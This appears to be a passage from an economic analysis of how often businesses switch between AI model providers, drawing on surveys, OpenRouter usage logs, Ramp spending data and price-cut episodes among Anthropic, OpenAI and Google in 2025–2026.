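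Andreessen Horowitz concluded in both its surveys that switching costs are rising. In 2025 it attributed the rise to the extra engineering that agents require, citing interviews and a survey question about how hard it is to change models. Its 2026 evidence is less direct, mostly that companies kept older OpenAI models because they "work well enough". The firm has invested in the lab with the earliest lead, so it would benefit if early customers were hard for rivals to win over, but its engineering explanation is convincing despite that interest.

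Practice and better tools, however, can make switching easier. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first change of model, but only a couple of weeks once it had a set of tests and a routine for fixing the prompts that failed. Models can also do some of the rewriting. In Kim's study, 43% of the changes listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author. If this continues, moving agents to a new model could become more complicated without becoming more expensive.

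Verint's choice also shows that a better model doesn't guarantee a lab the work. Anthropic lost the product even though its successor model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, gave the most correct answers of all the candidates. Haiku cost more and was missing from three of the four non-US regions in Verint's comparison. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for jobs that involve files.

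### How long a swap takes, and how often it goes wrong

In October 2026, the technology news outlet VentureBeat asked about replacements in a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Unlike Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz, VentureBeat isn't an investor in the labs, though it runs industry events where suppliers speak.

Of all respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Among those:

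- 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model itself, including 36% who said it took more than a month;
- 13% said it took almost no effort;
- 55% said the new model did as well as the old one or better;
- 45% said either that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model.

These answers make the $70,000 cost of a swap in the earlier examples look plausible for a large customer. If an engineer costs $5,000 a week, that sum pays for three engineers for a little over a month. The answers also suggest that a swap has close to a one in two chance of working at the first attempt, which is the more pessimistic of the odds used in those examples.

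The 45% includes companies that reworked their applications and kept their spending on the new model, as well as companies that moved it back to the old one. Marshall doesn't give separate figures, so the share of swaps that lasted could be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%.

VentureBeat's question also covers any replacement, including one from the same developer. If Menlo's proportions still hold, most of these swaps were upgrades from the same lab, so the figures are a poor measure of the cost of leaving a lab, though they suggest that staying is expensive too. VentureBeat didn't ask why companies swapped models, which parts they had to rework, or whether they used a router.

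Companies still need to test models when they use a router, which is software that automatically chooses a model for each request. Varun Talwar, co-founder of Tetrate, a startup that sells a router, said it isn't yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task. Customers try it with one team first, and make it the default only if the answers are as good as before and the bill is lower. Sudhanshu Bist, an engineering executive at the freelance marketplace Upwork, said he would happily change models partway through a coding challenge but would "probably stick to the existing model" in a live system.

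Executives tend to underestimate how hard it is to switch AI suppliers until they try it. Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications, surveyed 542 US executives about depending on an AI supplier. eCommerceNews' *Zapier survey warns of AI vendor lock-in in enterprises* (2026) reports that 89% believed they could switch within a month, but 58% of those who had tried said the switch failed or took far more effort than they expected.

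Two-thirds of Zapier's respondents had tried to move between AI platforms. This figure may be so much higher than Menlo's 11% because Zapier counted failed attempts and asked about AI vendors in general, which can include chatbots and finished applications as well as models. Zapier also has a commercial interest in firms worrying about lock-in, since it sells a way to avoid it.

### Adding a lab without leaving one

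A firm can add a developer without dropping one, so surveys can find both that most firms buy from several developers and that few switch vendors. Suppose a bank runs ten applications on OpenAI's models, each costing $100,000 a year. Over the next year it builds fifteen more at the same cost, all on Claude. The bank would truthfully tell a pollster that it hasn't switched, because it hasn't replaced the model in any application. OpenAI still earns $1 million a year from the bank, but its share of the bank's spending on models has fallen from 100% to 40%.

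The shares Menlo reports could have come about without any existing spending moving between labs. Menlo estimates that business spending on deploying AI grew 5.4-fold between the 2025 and 2026 reports. If API spending grew at the same rate, and every dollar that went to a lab in 2025 went to the same lab in 2026, about 81% of the 2026 total would be new spending. To reach the reported shares, Anthropic would have needed 58% of that new spending, OpenAI 32% and Google 6%.

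A supplier can therefore lose share steeply even when few existing customers switch. Google's share could have fallen from 21% to 9% without any customer moving an existing application away from it, while its API revenue grew about 2.3-fold. Some customers no doubt did move work, in which case Google won more than 6% of the new spending.

Old applications can keep earning a lab money for a long time. In Andreessen Horowitz's 2025 survey, 67% of OpenAI's users had live applications running on models that were no longer at the frontier, compared with 41% of Google's and 27% of Anthropic's. A lab with customers like OpenAI's would probably lose revenue more slowly if it stopped improving its models. Anthropic's customers tend to want the newest model, so its revenue is more exposed to a pause. In the January 2026 survey, 75% of them had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in live use.

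### Agent platforms may hold customers longer

Labs also sell agent platforms, the software that controls when each agent runs, what it is allowed to access and what happens if a step fails. A company can easily send one job to Claude and the next to GPT. VentureBeat has argued that a platform is harder to replace because the company builds its agents on top of it. If so, a lab could keep some of its platform customers' spending even after its models fell behind.

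Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on VentureBeat's August survey of 169 respondents at organisations with 100 or more employees. Of these organisations, 75 used OpenAI's platform, and 52 of those (69%) called it their main one. Anthropic's platform had 45 users, of which 17 (38%) called it their main one. Anthropic came closer to OpenAI on future interest, with 36 respondents considering its platform for the next 12 months and 41 considering OpenAI's.

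These figures are too unstable to show a trend. Microsoft led VentureBeat's April–May survey, followed by Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Companies don't rebuild their agents every month, so the changes must come mostly from differences in who answered. Respondents choose to take part, and the August group leaned towards mid-sized companies outside the technology industry.

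Firms also don't seem committed to one platform. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an earlier group of 107 firms, 85% of which used two or more platforms. About two-thirds planned to change platforms within a year. These plans may include adding a platform as well as dropping one, and the 15% who said they would act within three months are probably a better guide to actual changes than the rest.

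### Expectations and actual spending

Buyers' forecasts of their own spending deserve little weight. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that executives in Andreessen Horowitz's January 2026 survey expected OpenAI to get 53% of their spending on models in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each. By September, Menlo put Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 31%. The two firms surveyed different kinds of company, so the difference doesn't prove the executives wrong. They expected OpenAI's share to fall only three points in a year, while their total spending on models grew by about 65%. Buyers who exceed their budgets by as much as Menlo's average respondent can't know in January which vendors will get the extra money.

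Even when buyers accurately report a past switch, they usually don't say how much spending moved or when. "We replaced the model" could refer to a $5,000 application or a $5 million one. A firm that reports in September that it changed supplier during the past year may have done so a week after a rival's release or eight months after it. For a lab deciding whether it can afford a six-month pause, how soon customers leave after a rival's release matters as much as how many leave.

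## What usage logs show when a new model is released

Usage logs count the tokens each model handles every day, so they can show when customers moved their work and how much they moved. The best public logs come from OpenRouter, a company founded in 2023 that runs a router anyone can use. It lets customers use more than 400 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through one API "without rewriting code or renegotiating contracts", according to Orrick's *OpenRouter to be Acquired by Stripe to Help Businesses Optimize Token Routing* (2026). By August 2026, OpenRouter was processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day for more than 10 million developers and companies, by its own count, reported in ChannelLife.

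A customer switches models on OpenRouter by changing the model's name in its requests. The account, billing and request format stay the same, so the main work left is testing. If OpenRouter customers stay with a worse or more expensive model, contracts and incompatible code can't be the main reason.

OpenRouter publishes each model's daily token count, so outsiders can see what customers actually did around a release date.

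### Three releases in early 2025

Fradkin collected these counts for 249 models between January 11 and April 11, 2025. For each of three releases, he picked older models that should have competed with the new one and looked for a drop in their use. Use of all three new models jumped quickly, then levelled off within a few weeks. He judged from charts where that use came from, and gave no percentages. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with more releases, comparing the 20 days before each one with the 20 days after.

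Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released on February 24, and its users came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The older model's token usage fell by almost as much as the new model's rose, while usage of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 continued as before.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, released on February 5, was fast and cheap but not at the frontier. It soon processed more tokens than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, but use did not fall for any of them, including Google's own Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fradkin concluded that the new model had expanded the market.

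Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model, in late March as a free trial version with usage limits. Again, no other model's use dropped when it arrived. But Demirer and colleagues found that use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's V3 stopped growing as use of Gemini 2.5 Pro grew.

The table includes two of the later releases that Demirer and colleagues studied.

| New model | Use taken from the same developer | Use taken from rivals | New use on OpenRouter |
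|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Nearly all | None visible | Little |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, May 2025 | Nearly all | None visible | Little |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | None visible | None visible | Nearly all |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March–April 2025 | None visible | No sudden drop, but two rivals stopped growing | Most |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Not reported | None visible | Nearly all |

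"New use" here means use whose source the charts don't show. Some of it was probably work that nobody had given to a model before. Some could have come from customers who had been buying a rival's model directly and tried the new one through OpenRouter, in which case the rival lost revenue that isn't recorded in these logs. The new model could also have taken a little use from each of many small models. Fradkin's method assumes that a release doesn't draw people to OpenRouter, which is doubtful for a model that is free there. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was free in the coding application Roo Code when it gained its large share.

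A model can also lose share without losing usage if the total is growing. Use of OpenRouter rose from around 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion during Fradkin's three months, so a model whose use stayed constant would have lost four-fifths of its share, but its usage chart would have shown no decline. Demirer and colleagues' figures for the whole year make the labs' positions look much less secure than the charts of single releases do. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took share from both after August. The ten models that handled about 60% of tokens in December had handled about 30% in September, and none had existed in February.

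So rivals gained mostly by winning new work, as with the bank that kept its old applications on OpenAI's models and built the next fifteen on Claude. The evidence from Claude is worrying for a lab that stops releasing models, even though Anthropic's customers stayed with Anthropic. Within weeks of Anthropic releasing a better model, they dropped one that had been among the best available a few months earlier. If a rival had released the better model instead, some of them would presumably have switched to it, though neither these charts nor the surveys can show how many.

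Microsoft's records of its Azure cloud service show an equally quick response among customers that are probably more established companies. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of Azure customers using the two most popular older models fell immediately and steeply. Those models were almost certainly OpenAI's too, since Azure had no other widely used models at the time.

### How much applications and firms spread their use

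Fradkin also looked at which models four popular applications used. In the coding applications Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used most and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second, with substantial use of DeepSeek, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a test version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. SillyTavern, which people use to chat with fictional characters, relied most on DeepSeek and Claude. Shapes Inc, another chat application, mainly used Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model, both cheap and fast.

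This is good evidence that no model suits everyone, but weaker evidence that individual customers use more than one provider. Cline and Roo Code let each programmer choose a model. If half of them always used Claude and half always used Gemini, the application's totals would look the same as if every programmer split their use evenly between the two.

Azure's records follow individual firms and show much less spreading of work across models. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave over 90% of their work to one model, although a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15%. The researchers think most firms were experimenting.

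The Azure figures seem to conflict with the Andreessen Horowitz survey, in which 81% of large companies were using or testing three or more model families. But Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models during this period, so a firm that bought GPT-4o from Microsoft and Claude from Amazon would count as using one model. The Azure figures are still a reason for caution about survey answers, because a firm can truthfully say that it uses several models while using one of them for nearly all its work.

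### Why customers kept paying more for Claude

In Fradkin's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in use on OpenRouter in spring 2025. This is puzzling because customers could have switched to Gemini by editing one line. Gemini cost $1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Claude. It also scored 72.9% on a public test of programming in several languages, compared with 60.4% for Claude without its extended reasoning.

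He suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the tests missed, benefited from its brand, or worked better with coding tools. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* adds that trying out models may be expensive, which would make switching costs larger than they look.

That last explanation deserves more weight than the "one line" suggests, because checking the answers was much of the work when Verint replaced its model. Testing also takes about the same effort whether or not the new model is better, so a customer that is fairly happy with its current model may never test another.

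Much of the demand is also for models weaker than the best one. In December 2025, the strongest model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7 on an index that combines several tests, but 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. Programmers generally used models close to the frontier, while people translating text or playing games with fictional characters used weaker ones. A lab that fell one generation behind would still have a model good enough for most of this work. But it would compete with open-weight models, which Demirer and colleagues found to be roughly 90% cheaper than closed models with the same score.

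A lab could lose customers fastest in programming. The most-used Claude model for programming changed from 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, each time right after the new model's release. By contrast, users asking trivia questions or writing marketing copy hadn't yet moved to the latest version of their favourite Gemini model. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's use on OpenRouter in 2025, so Anthropic earned most of its money on the platform from the customers quickest to switch models.

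### Who is still using a model five months later

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, is the largest study of OpenRouter's logs. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers had the time, model and size of each request, but not its text. Both sponsors have an interest in how people see this market. Andreessen Horowitz owns part of OpenAI and, according to ChatAI's *AI Gateway Startup OpenRouter Hits $1.3B Valuation After 5x Token Growth*, co-led a funding round for OpenRouter with Menlo Ventures.

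To measure how long people stay, the researchers grouped a model's users into cohorts by the month they started using it, then counted how many of each cohort used it in each later month. Someone who stops using the model for two months and then returns counts as retained from the month they return, so a cohort's retention curve can rise as well as fall.

Most cohorts shrank quickly, but the models differed:

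- About 40% of the people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in month five. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro's June 2025 cohort, and later cohorts of both models did substantially worse.
- GPT-4o mini kept many of the users who joined in its launch month, July 2024, and few of those who joined later.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no cohort that stayed, although Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the most heavily used models on the platform.
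- Some of DeepSeek's users left and came back. Retention rose around month three for the April 2025 cohort of its R1 model, for example.

Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well a model fits a customer's task. Some customers have a task that no existing model can do well enough. They try each new frontier model, and when one works, they build their software around it and stop looking. Fewer of these tasks remain unsolved when later models are released, so users of those models gradually leave. On this account, the first lab to solve a task can keep the customer even after rivals catch up.

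The retention curves don't establish this, but if it is right, a lab that stopped improving its models would keep part of its revenue for a good while.

Early users may stay longer because of who they are rather than how well the model suits them. Suppose 1,000 people try a model in its launch month. Half are professional developers, 70% of whom will still be active five months later whichever model they use, and half are curious visitors, 10% of whom will. Retention is 40%. If the 1,000 people who arrive three months later include only 100 professionals and 900 visitors, retention is 16%. The curves would look like the study's even though the model fits everyone equally well in both months. Comparing the same people's retention on other models would help rule this out, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

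The dates also seem to conflict with the claim that a model wins its lasting users only when it reaches the frontier. OpenRouter's customers could use Gemini 2.5 Pro without the trial limits from early April, so the June cohort wasn't the first to find it, unless the study counted a later version as a separate model.

Inertia could also produce a flat curve. A company might put a model into a small internal tool and not revisit the choice for a year. The company would count as a loyal user each month, whether or not the model was still the best fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept substantial use after Claude 4 Sonnet came out, even though Anthropic charged nearly the same for both and Claude 4 Sonnet did better on tests. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that the models differ in ways tests don't capture. It could just as well mean that many customers hadn't yet tried the newer model.

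Inertia can't be the only explanation, because so many Claude users moved within weeks. DeepSeek's returning users are also evidence of this if they came back because they had tried another model and liked it less, but they might have come back because a project restarted. My best guess is that all three explanations apply, and that selection matters more than the study allows for.

Why customers stay matters to a lab that has stopped improving its models. Those who stay because the model suits them will leave once a rival's suits them better, and rivals will be trying to build one that does. Customers who stay out of inertia will leave slowly whatever rivals do, but they may also be the ones who spend little. A fairly cheap way to test for inertia would be to offer a random group of customers a free trial of a rival's model on their own tasks. If many more of them switched than customers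 who weren't offered the trial, then the cost of testing had been keeping them from switching.

Even the cohorts with good retention lost 60% of their users in five months, but this figure overstates the labs' losses. Anthropic had released Claude 4.5 Sonnet by October, the May cohort's fifth month, and a customer who upgraded to it counts as having left Claude 4 Sonnet. The study also measures retention by number of users rather than by spending, so a user who sends one request a month counts the same as one who spends $100,000.

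### Old versions alongside new ones

Open-weight models also show how long old versions stay in use, because other companies can keep running them after the developer has moved on to newer ones. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses request logs from October to December 2025 from AI Ping, a mostly Chinese service that routes requests among companies hosting these models.

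Customers were still using many old versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together received 32% of requests to the models in the comparison, while the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 received about 25%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B remained in use after its successors came out. The researchers think customers may keep a version because they have already tested it, tuned their instructions to it and worked out what it costs.

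They also warn against concluding too much from their figures, which are totals for one quarter. The 32% could be a stable share, or it could be falling and already halfway to zero. They say that showing inertia would require tracking use from each release date, or tracking groups of customers as they moved from one version to the next. They are right to be careful, and the warning applies equally to anyone who uses their figures to argue that a stalled lab would be safe. Several of them work for AI Ping, which sells the routing they found valuable.

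*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) tracks usage over a year rather than a single quarter, although it draws on a different set of logs. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and R1 dominated traffic in the early months. Their shares then declined while newer models such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more prominent, and traffic spread over more models. Old versions can therefore be in heavy use at a given moment even as they lose share.

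Aubakirova and colleagues found a similar pattern on OpenRouter. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled more than half of all open-weight tokens in late 2024, but a year later no open-weight model had more than about a quarter. Developers who frequently released updates kept their share better than those who didn't. This comparison is about the best evidence in the logs of what happens to a developer that stops updating its models. But open-weight models compete on price and are easy to swap for one another, so a closed lab would probably lose share more slowly.

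### What customers do when prices change

Aubakirova and colleagues also compared models' prices with their usage. On average, a model that was 10% cheaper had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, so they concluded that customers aren't very sensitive to price.

The flat line between price and usage probably can't predict what would happen if Anthropic changed its price, because it compares different models and the expensive ones are generally better. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $1.94 per million tokens and had enormous use, while one of IBM's small models cost less than 4 cents and had hardly any. If the two were equally good, the difference in usage would be evidence about the effect of price. Because they aren't, the flat line mostly shows that customers will pay for quality.

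Demirer and colleagues got closer to an answer by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. A 10% lower price went with about 11% more use, many times the effect in the flat line. Some of that difference arises because OpenRouter's software favours cheaper hosts when the customer doesn't choose one. The 11% figure also measures switching between sellers of an identical product, so it should be higher than the figure for switching between Claude and Gemini.

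*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student study at New York University, also covers closed models. Because individual models' prices rarely change, Lisk tracked the average price of each developer's flagship, middle and cheap tiers from August 2025 to February 2026. He estimated that a 10% price cut raises usage by about 8%, so the cut would reduce the developer's revenue by about 3%. A lab that had fallen behind could therefore keep some usage by cutting prices, but it would not recover its lost revenue that way.

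Lisk also divided the models into closed and open-weight groups, and found that customers were about 15 times more responsive to price changes within a group than across groups. When one closed product became more expensive, the customers who left it mostly switched to other closed products. This suggests that a stalled lab was more likely to lose customers to OpenAI or Google than to DeepSeek, at least until early 2026. However, Lisk had to assume the size of the whole market, and another reasonable assumption raises the 8% figure to 11%. He also chose the two groups in advance, so he couldn't have discovered whether the market divides along some other line.

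### The open-weight surge of 2026

In late 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues wrote that open-weight models had reached an "equilibrium" at roughly 30% of tokens. About six months later, at the start of June 2026, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to named models, according to Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026). Chinese models alone later reached 60% of the tokens used by US businesses on OpenRouter, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

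Use of the top four US labs' closed models grew even as those labs lost share. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* estimates that it rose from 0.34 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion, a 39-fold increase. The labs also lost a smaller share of spending than of tokens. At the average prices reported alongside Menlo's 2026 survey, competing models with 69% of tokens would bring in about 29% of the spending, which is still a lot of revenue for the labs to lose. The labs lost share while they were releasing new models every few weeks.

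These 2026 figures are totals for the platform and don't track which models lost usage to each release, so they can't show whether customers moved existing work to the cheaper models or gave them new work. Lindy, the startup that left Claude for DeepSeek, did move existing work, and said it cut the cost of running its models by 90%. But few such cases are public, and companies with large savings have a strong reason to publicize them.

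The average frontier model leads for 41 days, according to *the ai colander* (Tunguz, 2026). If that rate held, a lab that paused for six months would miss four or five changes of leader. Usage appears to shift more slowly. Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model on OpenRouter typically kept its place for a few months.

### What OpenRouter doesn't see

OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. In April 2025, its customers spent a little over $200,000 a day, or about $73 million a year. Menlo estimated business spending on APIs at $3.5 billion at the start of that year and $8.4 billion by the middle, so OpenRouter's share was between 1% and 2%. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter's yearly revenue had reached $140 million by July 2026, which at a fee of about 5% implies $2.8 billion a year in spending on models.

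Most of what large companies buy directly from a lab or through a cloud provider doesn't pass through OpenRouter, and neither does ordinary use of the ChatGPT and Claude apps. The coding tool Cursor, one of the largest buyers of models, either didn't use OpenRouter or didn't disclose it when Fradkin did his study. Large customers can also build their own router or get one from a supplier they already have. Sacra lists Cursor, the data company Databricks and the expense-management company Ramp among the suppliers that now offer routing.

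Its customers are unusual. Many are startups and individual developers, and more than half of use comes from outside the United States. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November, while role-playing with fictional characters made up about half of the use of open-weight models. A bank choosing a model for its call centre may behave differently.

OpenRouter's logs probably overstate switching in some ways and understate it in others. People who sign up for OpenRouter want to be able to change models, so they probably switch more readily than most businesses. A customer that settles on Claude may also leave OpenRouter for a direct contract with Anthropic, which the logs would record as a loss for Claude. But many of OpenRouter's customers have small bills, which gives them less reason to switch than the large customers whose departure would cost a stalled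 lab the most revenue.

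## The shift in spending between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Business spending on models moved towards Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI began to win some of it back in the summer. The most detailed record comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to US companies and publishes monthly figures based on their transactions. The figures include subscriptions and direct purchases from the labs as well as API use, so they cover many customers who never use a router.

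Those customers still aren't typical, since many are startups and technology firms. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, notes that the data leave out large corporations that use other expense systems, such as American Express. Ramp also sells software for managing spending on tokens, so it benefits when companies worry about their AI bills.

### Anthropic takes the lead

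Spending shifted first among new customers, as switching-cost theory predicts. In early December 2025, OpenAI led Anthropic 60 to 40 in spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time. The split was even by early January, and by mid-March Anthropic had more than 73%, according to Ramp data in Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026).

The number of firms paying each lab changed more slowly. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* gives the January figures, and its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* gives those for April, when Anthropic first passed OpenAI. The May and July figures below are calculated from the changes Ramp reported a month later.

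| Month in 2026 | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI | Anthropic's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | −16.4 |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| *Ramp changes its method* | | | |
| May | 41.0% | 39.6% | 1.4 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 3.2 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

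Both labs seem to gain about seven points between April and May, but most of that jump comes from a change of method. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains that Ramp had improved how it tracks vendors and was now using data from more than 70,000 firms, compared with more than 50,000 for the April figures (VentureBeat, 2026). The same post describes OpenAI as flat, although OpenAI's figure rises from 32.3% to 39.6% between the two months. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, before the method changed, so the new method didn't cause that shift.

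Low prices don't explain Anthropic's rise. Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, notes that both labs released new frontier models in April at higher API prices. Both also moved to end deep discounts for business customers, who tend to sign year-long deals, and charge them those API prices. Willison thinks the labs could do this because businesses had become willing to pay a lot for their coding and general-purpose agents.

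Anthropic was already showing signs of trouble, though. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*, a news summary from May, reports warnings from Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, that a shortage of computing capacity had made Anthropic's service worse. Uber had used up its entire 2026 AI budget on Claude within a few months. Even so, Anthropic kept adding customers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that it gained 1.4 points in June, while OpenAI lost 0.1.

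### OpenAI starts growing faster

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July. The Financial Times, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (the current rate projected over a full year) had risen 35% in the quarter to date and passed $40 billion, after a sluggish start to the year (cited in Willison, 2026). That implies about $30 billion at the end of June. In late August, Kitson reported that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic, and that Kharazian linked this to the appeal of OpenAI's latest products to developers.

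Ramp's count of firms shows almost none of OpenAI's growth. Anthropic's lead grew in August, narrowed in September when OpenAI gained 1.1 points, and was wider than ever in October. So either OpenAI's existing customers were spending more, or the growth came from consumers and from companies outside Ramp's sample. Higher spending by existing customers is quite possible, because 1% of Ramp's firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If each of those firms moved a quarter of its spending from one lab to the other, the first lab would lose about a fifth of its revenue from Ramp's customers without losing any customers.

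OpenRouter's customers shifted their spending much more than Ramp's did. The Wall Street Journal reported in October that, among about 120,000 businesses using OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of spending on the two labs fell from three-quarters early in the year to about half by September.

### Both labs cut prices

In August and early September, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a series of price cuts. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that Ramp customers paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. At the lower price, a lab has to sell about 70% more tokens to earn what it earned in March.

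List prices account for only part of that fall. The average also drops when a customer moves work to a cheaper model or reuses stored text. Ramp had heard from companies making cheaper models the default for all their staff. Most of the growth in volume came from mid-priced models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. Fortune (2026) reported that frontier models' share of use on Ramp fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

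The cuts went on through the autumn:

- Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5.5 a fifth below Opus 5. The cost of a typical task fell by about 40%, twice as much as the list price, so the new model must also have needed fewer tokens.
- In October, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, its cheapest model, with a 90% price cut to match OpenAI's Luna, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.
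- In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came out at 20% less than the version before it.

In *The AI boom has a new complication*, Phillips (2026) shows that a second index, from the research company Silicon Data, fell alongside Ramp's. Phillips also cautions that no single token price captures all activity. By early November, Ramp's average had dropped another 21% in a month.

Cheap open-weight models may be pushing the labs' prices down even where few businesses use them. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that these models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Ramp estimates that at most 6.4% of its AI-buying customers use open-weight models. The estimate counts firms that pay a routing platform, so it misses any that run the models on their own computers, but it is still far below the 69% of tokens that such models handled on OpenRouter in June. If Patience is right, a lab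 would face pressure to lower its prices well before customers left for an open-weight rival.

### Spending in the autumn

The largest buyers cut back in August. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that the typical firm in Ramp's top 1% spent $9,873 per employee in July, 13% less in August and $9,568 in September. The median firm on Ramp spent $15.70 per employee in September.

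Ramp revises its newest figures heavily. It first put the top 1%'s July spending at about $7,400 per employee, raised that to $7,976 after more transactions came in, and had it at $9,873 a month later. When the latest month is incomplete and the one before it is not, spending can seem to fall when it hasn't, so a drop in the first release is weak evidence that customers are leaving until another month or two of data comes in. The August drop does look real, since it grew from 9.7% to 13% as the data filled in.

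Spending recovered modestly in October. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that spending among the top 1% reached a new high of $10,200 per employee. Spending on tokens grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic over the month. If both labs' prices fell by the average 21%, each sold over 25% more tokens for almost the same revenue.

OpenAI was therefore gaining on Anthropic, but slowly. In the week ending October 23, Anthropic received 60.5% of all token spending on Ramp. Even if OpenAI had received all the rest, it would need more than two years to catch up at October's growth rates. One month's growth is a poor basis for this forecast, and a good release by either lab could change it.

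SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, grew from 4.1% of Ramp's firms to 6.3% in October alone. Kharazian expects a three-way race that will push prices down further. He also found that customer service teams' share of the spending Ramp could assign to a department had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. He thinks much of this new demand suits fast, cheap models rather than the most capable ones.

### No recovery yet from Fable 5.2

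It is too early to say whether the November release and price cut brought spending back to Anthropic. Ramp's November update covers October, so the 1.1-point rise in Anthropic's customers came before Fable 5.2 was on sale.

The only later figure is bad for Anthropic, but it compares Anthropic with Google, not OpenAI. In early December, Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) reported that Google received 51.5% of OpenRouter spending on the two companies' models, after gaining more than ten points in a week. The gain followed the launch of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's sales there may not have fallen, because a rise of about half in Google's sales would have the same effect. Either way, the shift was very fast, and it happened within a month of Anthropic releasing a better and cheaper model.

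### Anthropic's revenue kept rising

Anthropic's revenue kept growing while OpenAI was catching up, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Its growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the amount it added fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. The third-quarter increase was still more than half of OpenAI's revenue for that quarter, which Rike and Buchanan put at $10 billion.

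Anthropic's growth slowed more sharply within the third quarter than the quarterly totals show. Its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, or about 18% a month. Based on the quarterly total, SaaStr estimates that it grew only 3% to 4% a month in August and September.

SaaStr calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew by $1.44 billion less in the third quarter than in the second. It cites an estimate by the financial site ZeroHedge, based on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, that price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Summer holidays may explain some of the rest. Spending falls by about 20% for two weeks over Christmas, which is roughly 3% of a quarter's revenue, and a similar dip in August would have reduced revenue by about $500 million. If both estimates are right, they account for $1.1 billion of the difference, and the remaining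 $300 million or so includes any work that customers moved to OpenAI.

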